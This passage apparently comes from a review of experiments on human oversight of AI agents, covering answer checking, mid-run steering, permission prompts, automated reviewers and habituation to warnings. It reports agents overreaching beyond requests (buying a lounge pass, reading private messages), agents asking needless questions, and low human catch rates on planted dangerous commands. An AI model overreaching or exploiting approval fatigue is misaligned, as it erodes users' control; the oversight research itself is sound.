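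Time pressure also affected the results. The system took about 90 seconds to answer a typed question, and the instructions suggested 20 minutes per draft. Over half the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one said it made them depend more on the AI. The analysis also excludes 12 of the 38 people who completed the study, including some who finished each task in under ten minutes without using the displays. Excluding people who don't use the displays is sensible in a study of how the display works, but an office would have users like them.

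### Reading the query instead of writing it

The most exact record a user of a data agent can check is often the query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions about three databases. Ten used a commercial tool in which OpenAI's GPT-4o turned questions into SQL that they could read and edit. The other ten wrote the SQL themselves.

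The people with the tool took 31% less time per question but got fewer right, 46% against 64%. With ten people in each group, that gap could be chance (p = 0.08). The 95% interval runs from 39 percentage points worse to 2 points better. For one participant the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that person the figure is 50%. Because speed and accuracy offset each other, both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without. (These are the revised results. The first version, from November 2025, reported the difference in accuracy in the opposite direction, and Ipeirotis and Zheng dropped its figures because they could not trace them to graded answers.)

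Of the 65 wrong answers from the group with the tool, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in a name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams. They got 39, which looked plausible, but the correct answer was 21.

Participants whose recordings were clear enough to analyse looked at tables, columns or the query itself on nearly every question, but they still missed many errors. Their satisfaction was a poor guide to whether they were right. With the tool, they correctly answered 57% of the questions on which they said something positive and 38% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Confusion was more informative, as they got 31% right when they had voiced confusion and 67% when they hadn't. Only four people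 with the tool had usable recordings, but the pattern resembles the one in the ordinary Magentic-UI trace, where unease was a useful sign.

Ipeirotis and Zheng state that they can't tell from their data how often the tool's users caught a wrong query. The software didn't save the model's first query, so a wrong final answer could have come from a user who accepted a wrong query or from one who made a correct one wrong by editing it. They propose planting wrong queries in a future experiment and recording every edit.

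The questions also came with hints that named the relevant columns and operations. A similar hint for the bed manager's question would have specified which beds count as available and prevented the error. The study therefore provides little evidence about assumptions, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found to be a common source of problems.

Attempts to make queries easier to check have had mixed results. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, a 2024 study by Zheng Ning and co-authors compared three aids (step-by-step explanations, a diagram and a dialogue) with editing the SQL directly, and found no significant overall gain in speed or accuracy. In the same year, a 30-person test of SQLucid, which links a plain-language explanation to the parts of the query and lets people edit it, found 85% accuracy, compared with 67% and 56% for two earlier tools. That test compared SQLucid with other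 aids rather than with plain editing, and Ning and co-authors used harder errors.

### A chat agent or a dashboard?

A user who doubts an agent's answer may want to look at the data without it. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compared a commercial dashboard with a GPT-4o agent in the Telegram messaging app. The 20 participants, 18 of whom had studied computer science, used data from a simulated factory to look up one fact and make one decision with each interface. One decision was which cutting machine would benefit most from switching off automatically when idle.

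The researchers measured accuracy, time and mental workload, and interviewed everyone afterwards. They conclude that the agent can make information easier to get, while the dashboard remains valuable for overview and verification. They add that these benefits may vary between tasks and need to be tested in larger studies.

The interviews are the most useful part for oversight. One participant described the agent as "one shot", because it answered without making them find and compare the numbers. Another felt more confident with the raw data on the dashboard. But participants had trouble with the dashboard too, for instance when they zoomed in on a machine and couldn't get back.

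When the agent seemed inconsistent, some participants repeated a question to see whether the answer changed. This can expose an unstable answer but not a consistent error, and the bed agent could easily report 72 beds every time. A dashboard may not provide an independent check, since it may draw on the same register as the agent.

Figliè and colleagues scored people's decisions on tasks that each had a single best answer. Someone who checked the agent's reply and someone who copied it without thinking would therefore score differently only when the agent was wrong. Participants also had no experience of the factory, so they lacked the kind of knowledge that might help a bed manager notice an odd figure.

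### An older dispute about explanations

Long before agents produced traces, researchers disagreed about whether explaining a system's advice helps people judge it. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and co-authors found that explanations can make people more likely to accept advice even when it is wrong. In the same year, Zana Buçinca and co-authors found that overreliance fell with "cognitive forcing", interface designs that make people think for themselves before they see or accept the advice. Helena Vasconcelos and co-authors argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking easier.

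These findings are compatible. An explanation that only supports an answer, such as "The bed total comes from the hospital's official register", gives people a reason to accept the answer whether or not it is right. "The total includes 5 beds closed for maintenance" also explains the number, but it lets the manager see in seconds that the number is wrong.

Experiments with language models have found similar effects. Martin-Boyle and colleagues summarise a study by Kim and co-authors in which explanations tended to increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while verifiable sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in a model's text also made people more wary. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested ways to make people more careful. According to the same summary, a simple, persistent disclaimer can be effective. Withholding the direct answer,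 so that people had to work more of it out themselves, reduced overreliance but often took more time. It did not reliably help people both accept good answers and reject bad ones.

An agent's trace is a much longer explanation, and the studies of Magentic-UI suggest that making it easier to check helps only if the check gives a different result when the answer is wrong. The new interface made the agent's account quicker to read, yet people caught no more errors, probably because the ticks repeated the agent's mistakes.

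None of the three studies made people commit to their own answer before seeing the agent's. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest combining such a step with their display, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same kind of friction. The step would not help a bed manager who didn't know about the closures, and she might soon tire of it if her figures matched the agent's every day.

### From the experiment to the ward

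Experiments like these are well suited to comparing displays, because the researchers know which answers are wrong and can show the same error in two ways. But they need many more judgements of wrong answers than the 24 in the third Magentic-UI study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 70%, a study would need about 140 such judgements with each display, and more if each person made several.

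A larger study of the same kind still wouldn't give a catch rate for everyday work. Participants in the second and third studies knew that their job was to judge the answer, and two-thirds of the answers were wrong in the second study and half in the third. A manager whose agent is right 92% of the time has much less reason to look closely. Participants expected to be less careful outside the study, and one said that people can "shut [their] brain off" when using such systems. But the manager knows her wards, and patients will suffer if she is wrong, so her catch rate could also be higher than the participants'.

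Participants in the third study took just under four minutes to check each answer with the ordinary trace and about 12 seconds less with the new interface. Over a shift of 30 answers, the new interface would save about six minutes. Several participants said they wouldn't put that much effort into everyday tasks, especially when little was at stake.

Most of these experiments also used questions with one agreed answer. In the first Magentic-UI study, where participants could change the task, several revised what they wanted after seeing a result. The bed manager might ask about Saturday at 8 a.m., see the forecast, and realise that the evening matters more. Changing her question wouldn't count as catching an error in these experiments, but it would keep the agent from answering the wrong question.

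## Experiments on stepping in while the agent works

In most of the experiments on finished answers, participants saw the agent's work only after the agent had finished. If the bed manager watched the agent as it ran, she might exclude the closed beds before the wrong count reached the chart and the transfer requests. But she would also have to watch the runs in which nothing goes wrong.

### Editing the plan and steering the steps

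In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online workers did six everyday tasks with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. For each task, it wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation, with no real money or bookings.

One group could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could steer the execution by accepting, commenting on or replacing each proposed action before it ran. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

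| Task | Agent's plan | Neither | Steered only | Edited only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Faulty | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
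| All tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, stepping in made almost no difference to accuracy. The group that both edited and steered was right 2 percentage points more often than the group that did neither, which could easily be chance. It also needed longer, and the researchers, who had estimated 30 minutes for the study, paid this group for 10 more. People who edited or steered reported a higher mental load and were less confident in the part they had worked on.

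The averages combine gains on some tasks with losses on others. In the currency task, the agent put two transactions into one step of its plan, but it could carry out only one action per step, so it missed a transaction. Splitting the step fixed this, though few people did it. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who steered the agent could replace the itinerary.

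Editing did harm when the plan was already right. The researchers scored the agent's plans for the last three tasks 5 out of 5, but the averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after participants edited them. In the alarm task, success fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and nobody steered the agent afterwards. Participants used the delete button more than the add and split buttons combined, and some complained that the plans were too detailed, so they may have removed details the agent needed. The analysis may slightly understate the harm because it excludes four people who produced more than three low-quality plans.

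Participants in the two groups that couldn't edit distrusted about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the correct ones, averaged across tasks, so they showed almost no ability to tell the two apart (a signal detection sensitivity of roughly zero). This scoring is harsh, though, because participants were asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome. The "faulty" credit card plan did so at least 72% of the time in these groups, while the "correct" trip plan usually failed. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request, which is also true of the bed agent's plan.

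These workers had no special knowledge of the tasks, and the fault in the currency plan was a formatting error. A manager who knows her wards might make better edits. But a newer agent probably writes more correct plans, so an editor would have fewer errors to fix and could damage more steps that were already right.

### Sharing the steps

Participants in that experiment couldn't return to the plan once execution had begun, so anyone who noticed the missing transaction then couldn't add a step. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for scientific researchers without this restriction. The user and the agent plan and carry out steps in the same document, switching between planning and execution as needed, and the document shows who is responsible for each step and its progress. A bed manager with such a document could assign the bed count to herself and leave the patient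 forecast to the agent. She would then use what she knows about the wards without first having to spot a mistake.

In *Cocoa*, the division of work is part of the plan. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that instead lets the user decide at every step. The agent highlights the part of the web page it plans to use and explains why. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the action runs. The user can also reject the action, do some steps by hand and then return control to the agent, which receives a record of what the user did.

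The researchers tried this on 27 web tasks with two models, GPT-4o and Llama 8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

| Who did the task | Success | Agent's steps per task | Person's steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o and a person | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | 0 |
| Llama 8B and a person | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A person alone | 89% | 0 | 9.9 |

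With GPT-4o, a person who took 15% of the steps roughly doubled the agent's success rate. The pair did only slightly better than a person working alone, completing 95% of the tasks instead of 89%, a difference of less than two tasks out of 27. With the weaker model, the pair did worse than the person alone, even though the person could have taken over at any time.

Three of the paper's authors acted as the users. They knew the system well and were motivated to pay attention, so the 95% is closer to the most that stepping in can achieve than to what ordinary users would achieve. The paper's step count also leaves out the effort of watching the agent. Following its 6.4 proposals, at up to five seconds each, could take half a minute.

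Users tended to intervene when the agent got stuck, for example by repeating an invalid action, or did something obviously wrong, such as opening "Customers" to look for an order. The bed agent did neither when it queried the register. The safety of the five-second rule also depends on the action. The rule would suit changing a filter on the ward chart, but not sending a transfer request, which could then go out while the manager was looking away.

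*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment in which people and agents share a workspace, and either can act or send a message at any time instead of waiting for a turn. When one changes something in the shared part, the software notifies the other. The tasks were planning trips, writing related-work sections for research papers, and analysing tables of data.

Real users preferred the results of the best collaborative agents to those of fully autonomous agents in 86% of cases for trip planning, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the research review. They may have favoured the collaborative results if they had helped to shape them. Communication failures occurred in 65% of the collaborative cases and failures of situational awareness in 40%.

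Tests with a simulated user, played by GPT-4o and given information about the task that the agent lacked, were less favourable. When GPT-4o also powered the agent, the autonomous agent delivered a trip plan within the step limit 87% of the time and the basic collaborative agent 75%. The collaborative agent's delivered plans scored higher (0.64 against 0.59 out of 1), but if undelivered plans count as zero, it averages 0.48 and the autonomous agent 0.52. In data analysis, the task most like the bed manager's, the basic collaborative agent delivered results less often, and those results scored lower (0.31 against 0.41).

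The simulated user had useful information in every session, but the user and agent sometimes failed to use it in time. The same could happen with a bed manager who knows about the closed bay if the agent never gives her a chance to mention it.

### What people see while they watch

A trace that grows while the agent works is harder to read than a finished one, particularly if several agents are running at once. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source dashboard for following such traces, which gives each agent a desk in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see the commands the agent ran, the files it produced, a timeline of how long each part took, and a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls and their results. They can also interrupt the agent's current turn with a message, rewrite the task for the agent to read after that turn, or switch models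 partway through.

Eight people answered factual questions about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had made. They took 38% less time per question with AgentGUI than with the agent's standard dashboard (90 versus 145 seconds, p = 0.023). They were also more accurate with AgentGUI (93% versus 80%), although part of that gap comes from one person who scored 50% with the standard dashboard.

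The researchers told people where to look in a trace, so the questions tested whether they could find something there, not whether they could judge if the agent was right.

AgentGUI can also steer agents automatically. Nobody watched or steered the runs that tested this feature, so the results don't measure human oversight. Small agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record. If any were missing, a larger language model audited the work and sent the agent instructions for fixing it. One audit raised completion for all four sizes of agent, with the largest gain from 44% to 78%. The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, so a bed forecast based on 72 beds would have counted as complete even if that number was wrong. Experiments with live human steering are left to future work.

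In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a study by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. All the tasks were on pages with "dark patterns", which are designs that push visitors into choices they might not want, such as sharing personal data. To oversee the agent, participants watched recordings of it. Letting the video run counted as approval and skipping it as refusal, so they could stop the agent but not redirect it.

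The paper's text reports that oversight helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its results table shows that participants avoided the manipulation more often as overseers in 10 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Each rate in the table is based on about 11 people.

Some of the improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a person, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Overseers avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time on the 11 tasks. On the five where the agent needed a person's decision, they avoided it 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. That is a real improvement if it holds up in a larger study, but the manipulation still succeeded almost half the time on those five tasks.

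Overseers also noticed manipulation slightly less often, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." The interface added to their mental load by showing the agent's written plan and its actions in separate panels. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

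Tang and colleagues explain that overseers noticed fewer manipulations yet avoided more of them because they often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, whether or not they had recognised one. This reflects a stricter criterion for letting the agent continue rather than better judgement. Every page contained a manipulation, so the study could not measure how many harmless runs the same caution would stop.

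Narrowed attention also makes it harder to spot what an agent left out, such as the bed agent's missing check for closures.

### Waits of a minute or two

These studies asked people to watch the agent, but at work, people who have just handed over a task have other things to do. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied what happens while the agent works by interviewing 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Their waits ranged from 15 seconds to several minutes, and they couldn't predict how long one would last or whether the agent would need them.

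Ten of the 12 participants often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes worked, as when one saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, but mostly it felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, which could absorb them for longer than they intended, and they still had to keep checking whether the agent had finished or got stuck.

The researchers then built Sidecar, a second chat beside the agent's own. It reads the conversation, the agent's reasoning and the work in progress, and a separate model lists decisions that the user's request didn't specify, along with ideas to explore. Users can ask Sidecar questions and draft their next instruction there. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so users can think aloud without triggering any action.

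Sixteen people made short videos or built small web tools, once with Sidecar and once without. The typical wait was about 75 seconds either way.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Feeling that attention was fragmented (median, out of 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

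Six participants used Sidecar to discover an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One realised from Sidecar what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. Without Sidecar, that participant had understood the agent's work only after seeing the finished screen. Others found that suggestions arrived too fast or concerned steps too far ahead, which contributed to the higher mental demand.

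The study measured where people spent their time and how they felt, but not whether the videos and tools were better. Participants could also stay on the tab without checking the work. Many paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat, so they depended on Sidecar to select what they saw. Five mentioned novelty as a reason for their interest, and that interest might not last through a month of daily use.

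The list of decisions is the most promising part for the bed manager, because a separate model reading the same query might list "counts every bed on the register" as a decision even if the agent never treated it as a choice. But the model would have to describe the decision in terms she uses. One designer in the study had no use for points about an algorithm and wanted to know where the agent got its fonts and spacing.

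### Choosing the moment

An agent that asked for help at the right time would spare people most of this watching, but some models ask when they don't need to. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells the agent to ship the draft addressed to Sam. There is only one such draft, but the agent asks which one. Four of the five small models in the study asked needless questions like this on more than 80% of clear requests. The researchers deliberately selected models with this fault, so the figure doesn't describe agents in general.

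In those four models, the internal activity correctly indicated that the request was clear, but the models asked a needless question anyway. Adding an instruction to the prompt increased the burden on the overseer. Altering the model's internal activity just before a needless question removed most of that burden. These tests used a rule-based program as the overseer, although human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts.

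The paper's measure of burden is useful beyond this fault. If an overseer watches W of N runs and steps in on I of them, the burden is

B = (W + 2I) / N

If the bed manager watches 20 of 30 runs and steps in five times, her burden is (20 + 10) / 30, or 1.0. If all five interventions were answers to needless questions and the agent stopped asking them, her burden would fall to 0.67, all of it from watching. The formula also leaves out errors in unwatched runs, so a manager who never looked would have a burden of zero. For that reason, the burden should be reported together with the catch rate.

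The value of an intervention depends on when it happens. The times below are invented, but the order would be the same in most hospitals.

| When the manager excludes the closed beds | What might alert her | What she and the agent have to redo | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent makes its forecast | A plan that says "count the beds" | One step of the plan | 1 minute |
| After the forecast, before any request goes out | A chart showing 20 usable beds in orthopaedics | The count, ranking, chart and draft requests, which she checks again | 5 minutes |
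| After four requests have gone out | A nurse's call about the closed bay | All of the above, plus five more requests and a call to the other hospital | 25 minutes |

The delay in the last row could be far longer than 25 minutes. If the other hospital has given its remaining beds to others in the meantime, up to five patients still need beds.

Correcting the count takes the least time before the agent starts, but that is also when she has the least information. Suppose she spends a minute reading the plan for each of 30 requests in a shift, 8% of the runs contain an error, and a plan reveals one error in ten. She would catch about one error every four shifts. Even if each catch saved her the full 24 minutes between the first row and the last, she would spend 30 minutes per shift reading plans to save about six.

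She is better off focusing on the second row. She can leave the agent alone for 75 seconds, and if the count is wrong when she comes back, she loses about another 75 seconds to the rerun, as long as the software holds the requests until she has looked at the forecast.

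## Experiments on approving or refusing a proposed action

The bed manager sees an approval prompt while the software holds the four transfer requests. The prompt can protect patients only if she refuses the requests she should refuse. Three experiments published in 2026 measured how often people refuse actions they should refuse, and the rates ranged from 14% to 76%. The designs differ too much to compare these rates directly, but each experiment helps explain why a prompt succeeds or fails.

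### What the prompt shows

An action can look harmless and still break a restriction that the user set earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor `report.csv`. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file several steps earlier from the full invoice rows. A prompt that names only the file and the recipient doesn't show the user where the file's contents came from.

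The researchers asked 80 unpaid volunteers to review actions proposed by an agent that handled email, calendars, shared documents and purchasing. Each volunteer made 12 decisions. Six of the proposals were legitimate and six broke a restriction, sometimes in a way that showed only in combination with earlier steps. Twenty people used each of four interfaces:

- **Plain prompt:** a short description of the action.
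- **Exact inputs:** the description plus the exact inputs to the tool.
- **Log:** the exact inputs, the user's original restriction, and a full record of events in time order.
- **Ledger:** the same facts as the log, organised around the consequence of the action.

The paper's Cumulative Consent Ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top and shows the exact action. Above the buttons, it states the combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This statement links to the events that support it. The ledger doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the restriction, so the reviewer has to judge that.

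| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions refused | Median time | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16 seconds | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23 seconds | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 39 seconds | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33 seconds | 1.77 | 0.19 |

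Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After adjustment, the ledger group approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions than the log group, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance, so it is exploratory. The ledger group decided about five seconds faster, but both groups found the work considerably more demanding than the plain-prompt group did.

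The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. The log and ledger groups each approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. The bed manager's wrong count also reaches the transfer requests through several steps.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

The groups with more information refused more unsafe actions, but they also refused more legitimate ones. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the pooled counts for each interface, separate accuracy from willingness to refuse. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.26 to 1.77, so people distinguished unsafe actions from legitimate ones more accurately. The criterion fell from 0.75 to 0.19, so they also needed less evidence to refuse. All four groups still had a positive criterion, which means they tended to approve, even though half the proposals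 were unsafe.

To see how much each change contributed, suppose the plain-prompt group had refused legitimate actions as often as the ledger group (14.2%) without getting any better at telling the two kinds apart. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives

z(catch rate) = d′ + z(false refusal rate)

and a catch rate of about 57%. The plain-prompt group caught 45% and the ledger group 76%. On this reckoning, about 12 of the 31 points gained came from greater willingness to refuse and about 19 from better judgement.

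That split is only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the rise of about 0.5 in d′ is roughly 0 to 1.1 by a standard approximation, and the true interval is probably wider because each person made 12 decisions. The difference in d′ between the log and the ledger is smaller than its standard error.

Extra refusals of legitimate actions matter more when unsafe actions are rare. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of them unsafe, and people behave as they did in the experiment. With the plain prompt, they would stop 9 unsafe actions and refuse about 82 legitimate ones, compared with 15 and about 139 with the ledger. For each additional unsafe action stopped, they would refuse about nine more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the consequences of a refusal, which may be minor if the user only has to open the attachment and look, but serious if a patient loses a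 bed while staff sort out the refusal. People who rarely see an unsafe action would probably also become less willing to refuse, so they would stop fewer unsafe actions and refuse fewer legitimate ones.

### Rules that leave the decision for later

Letting people make some decisions in advance can also reduce the work of approving actions. Yan tested the standing rules described earlier on 113 people without software backgrounds, who each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant proposed or took 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

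One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set one rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

| Measure | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
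|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

The rules reduced the number of prompts but, after adjustment, blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time they saved compared with approval of every action could be due to chance.

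Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent proposes something, though it may feel cautious. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Every request for private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without stopping anything useful. For these requests, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", which was reasonable because they didn't know what requests were coming.

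In the last row of the table, people approved 67% of overreach at the prompt with written rules and 40% without them. This difference can't establish that writing rules makes people more lenient, because the rules also determined who saw each prompt. Suppose 10 of 35 managers would refuse every request to share patients' names, and the other 25 would approve 60% of them. If all 35 see a request, 15 approve it, or 43%. If the 10 strict managers write a "never" rule, only the other 25 see the request, and the same 15 approvals become 60% even though nobody has become more lenient.

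Selection of this kind doesn't account for the weaker protection, though. Across all the overreach actions, including those that never reached a prompt, 60% ran in the rules group and 40% in the group that had to approve every action. Most participants in this comparison were randomly assigned. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among the 94 participants from the original randomised sample. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the rules design as a whole let more overreach through, but it doesn't explain why. Participants may have felt that their rules already protected them, or the four categories may have been too broad for a firm "never".

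Some of the overreach may also have been welcome. Calling the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, yet 88% of the people who decided on every action approved it. Other approvals are harder to explain that way. In 56 cases, participants in the rules group received a prompt under an "ask" rule about something they had said before the task that the assistant should never do. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

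The model in the automated-review group sent all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. If it had blocked actions instead of sending them to participants, it would have stopped all seven, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals and offer a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one particular recipient. This assumes the approvals reflect what the user wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A manager who had stopped reading the prompts could end up with a rule based on those approvals. Asking her to confirm the rule would help only if she read that prompt more carefully than the others.

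### People and a model reviewing the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment, which also had the lowest catch rate. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a workspace built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

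The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Early in a session, the testers stopped about 17% of commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped about 5%. The reviewer's block rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers stopped 6 commands that the reviewer allowed.

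| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the reviewer could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone.

One reason is that the testers missed many of the same commands as the reviewer. If their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the reviewer allowed, instead of 6. In practice, an automated reviewer could spare people most of the prompts and leave them more attentive. But even if the testers had caught 17% of those 116 commands, which was their rate early in a session, the combined total would have risen only to about 91%.

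In the earlier cost example, a $1.50 prompt was worth showing only if the person caught more than 15% of the wrong actions. These testers would fall just short of that rate on average, exceeding it early in a session but falling far below it after 50 prompts.

There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human review. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that automated review would become the default. The testers worked in an artificial workspace with none of their own files at risk, and each saw only one planted command. The commands were also obvious technical dangers, which should have made them easier to recognise than a subtle error.

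Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in the test that produced the 89% figure, so readers can't calculate d′ from the published figures. The test also didn't measure whether users still got a finished task that served its purpose after the reviewer blocked a command. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

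Hossain and colleagues provide some independent evidence for automatic blocking, and they did measure its effect on legitimate work. They built software that traces which data went into each file and blocks actions that break the user's restriction or that it can't assess. They ran two small language models through 120 tasks that each contained something meant to lead the agent astray. The models carried out 52 and 58 unsafe actions without the software, and 6 and 7 with it. With the software, each model also completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks.

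### Why people stop reading prompts

The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test resembles the habituation that researchers have long observed with security warnings, where people respond less to something as they see it repeatedly. In a 2014 experiment for *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people dismiss the same pop-up box repeatedly until some of its text changed. With an ordinary box, more repetition cut the proportion who responded to the change to about a third. Repetition had no such effect with two designs that made people interact with the changed text before continuing.

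Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated part of this work with an ordinary box and one that required people to move the cursor across the text. The following shares of people chose "no" the first time the text told them to.

| Boxes seen beforehand | Ordinary box | Cursor movement required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 15% | 37% |

The extra movement helped at every stage, but in this replication people still got worse over time, only more slowly. A bed manager who had to swipe across every patient count might also soon start swiping without reading the counts.

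Busse and colleagues then tested with 1,236 participants whether people pay more attention when they have something to lose. Some participants earned a small bonus for each properly signed message they accepted and lost all of it if they accepted an unsigned one. The bonus reduced the share of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points, while seeing 20 boxes beforehand increased it by 16. Anthropic's testers had no files of their own at risk, so developers at work may well catch more of the dangerous commands. If real stakes added 14 points to the testers' rate, they would still stop fewer than 28% of them.

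Habituation can also spread to a warning that a person has never seen. In a 2019 experiment, *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 participants classify pictures and dismiss a routine notification after each one. A single security warning appeared after either the first picture or the fifteenth. The share of people who clicked through the warning that looked most like the notification rose from about 25% after the first picture to 46% after the fifteenth. Two warnings that looked quite different showed no such rise. People were also no quicker to dismiss an unrelated picture of a duck after 14 notifications, which suggests that general fatigue was not the cause.

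Harmless prompts from a decision-support agent can therefore make users less attentive to the important ones. If the bed agent shows a permission prompt for each database query in the same grey box it later uses for transfer requests, the manager may have learned to click "approve" before the first transfer request appears. The transfer prompt should look different, and routine queries may not need a prompt.

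*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan and colleagues) used brain imaging and eye tracking over five days and found that people's attention to warnings dropped greatly and recovered only partly between workdays. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reported a three-week field experiment in which people heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much slower when the warnings' appearance varied.

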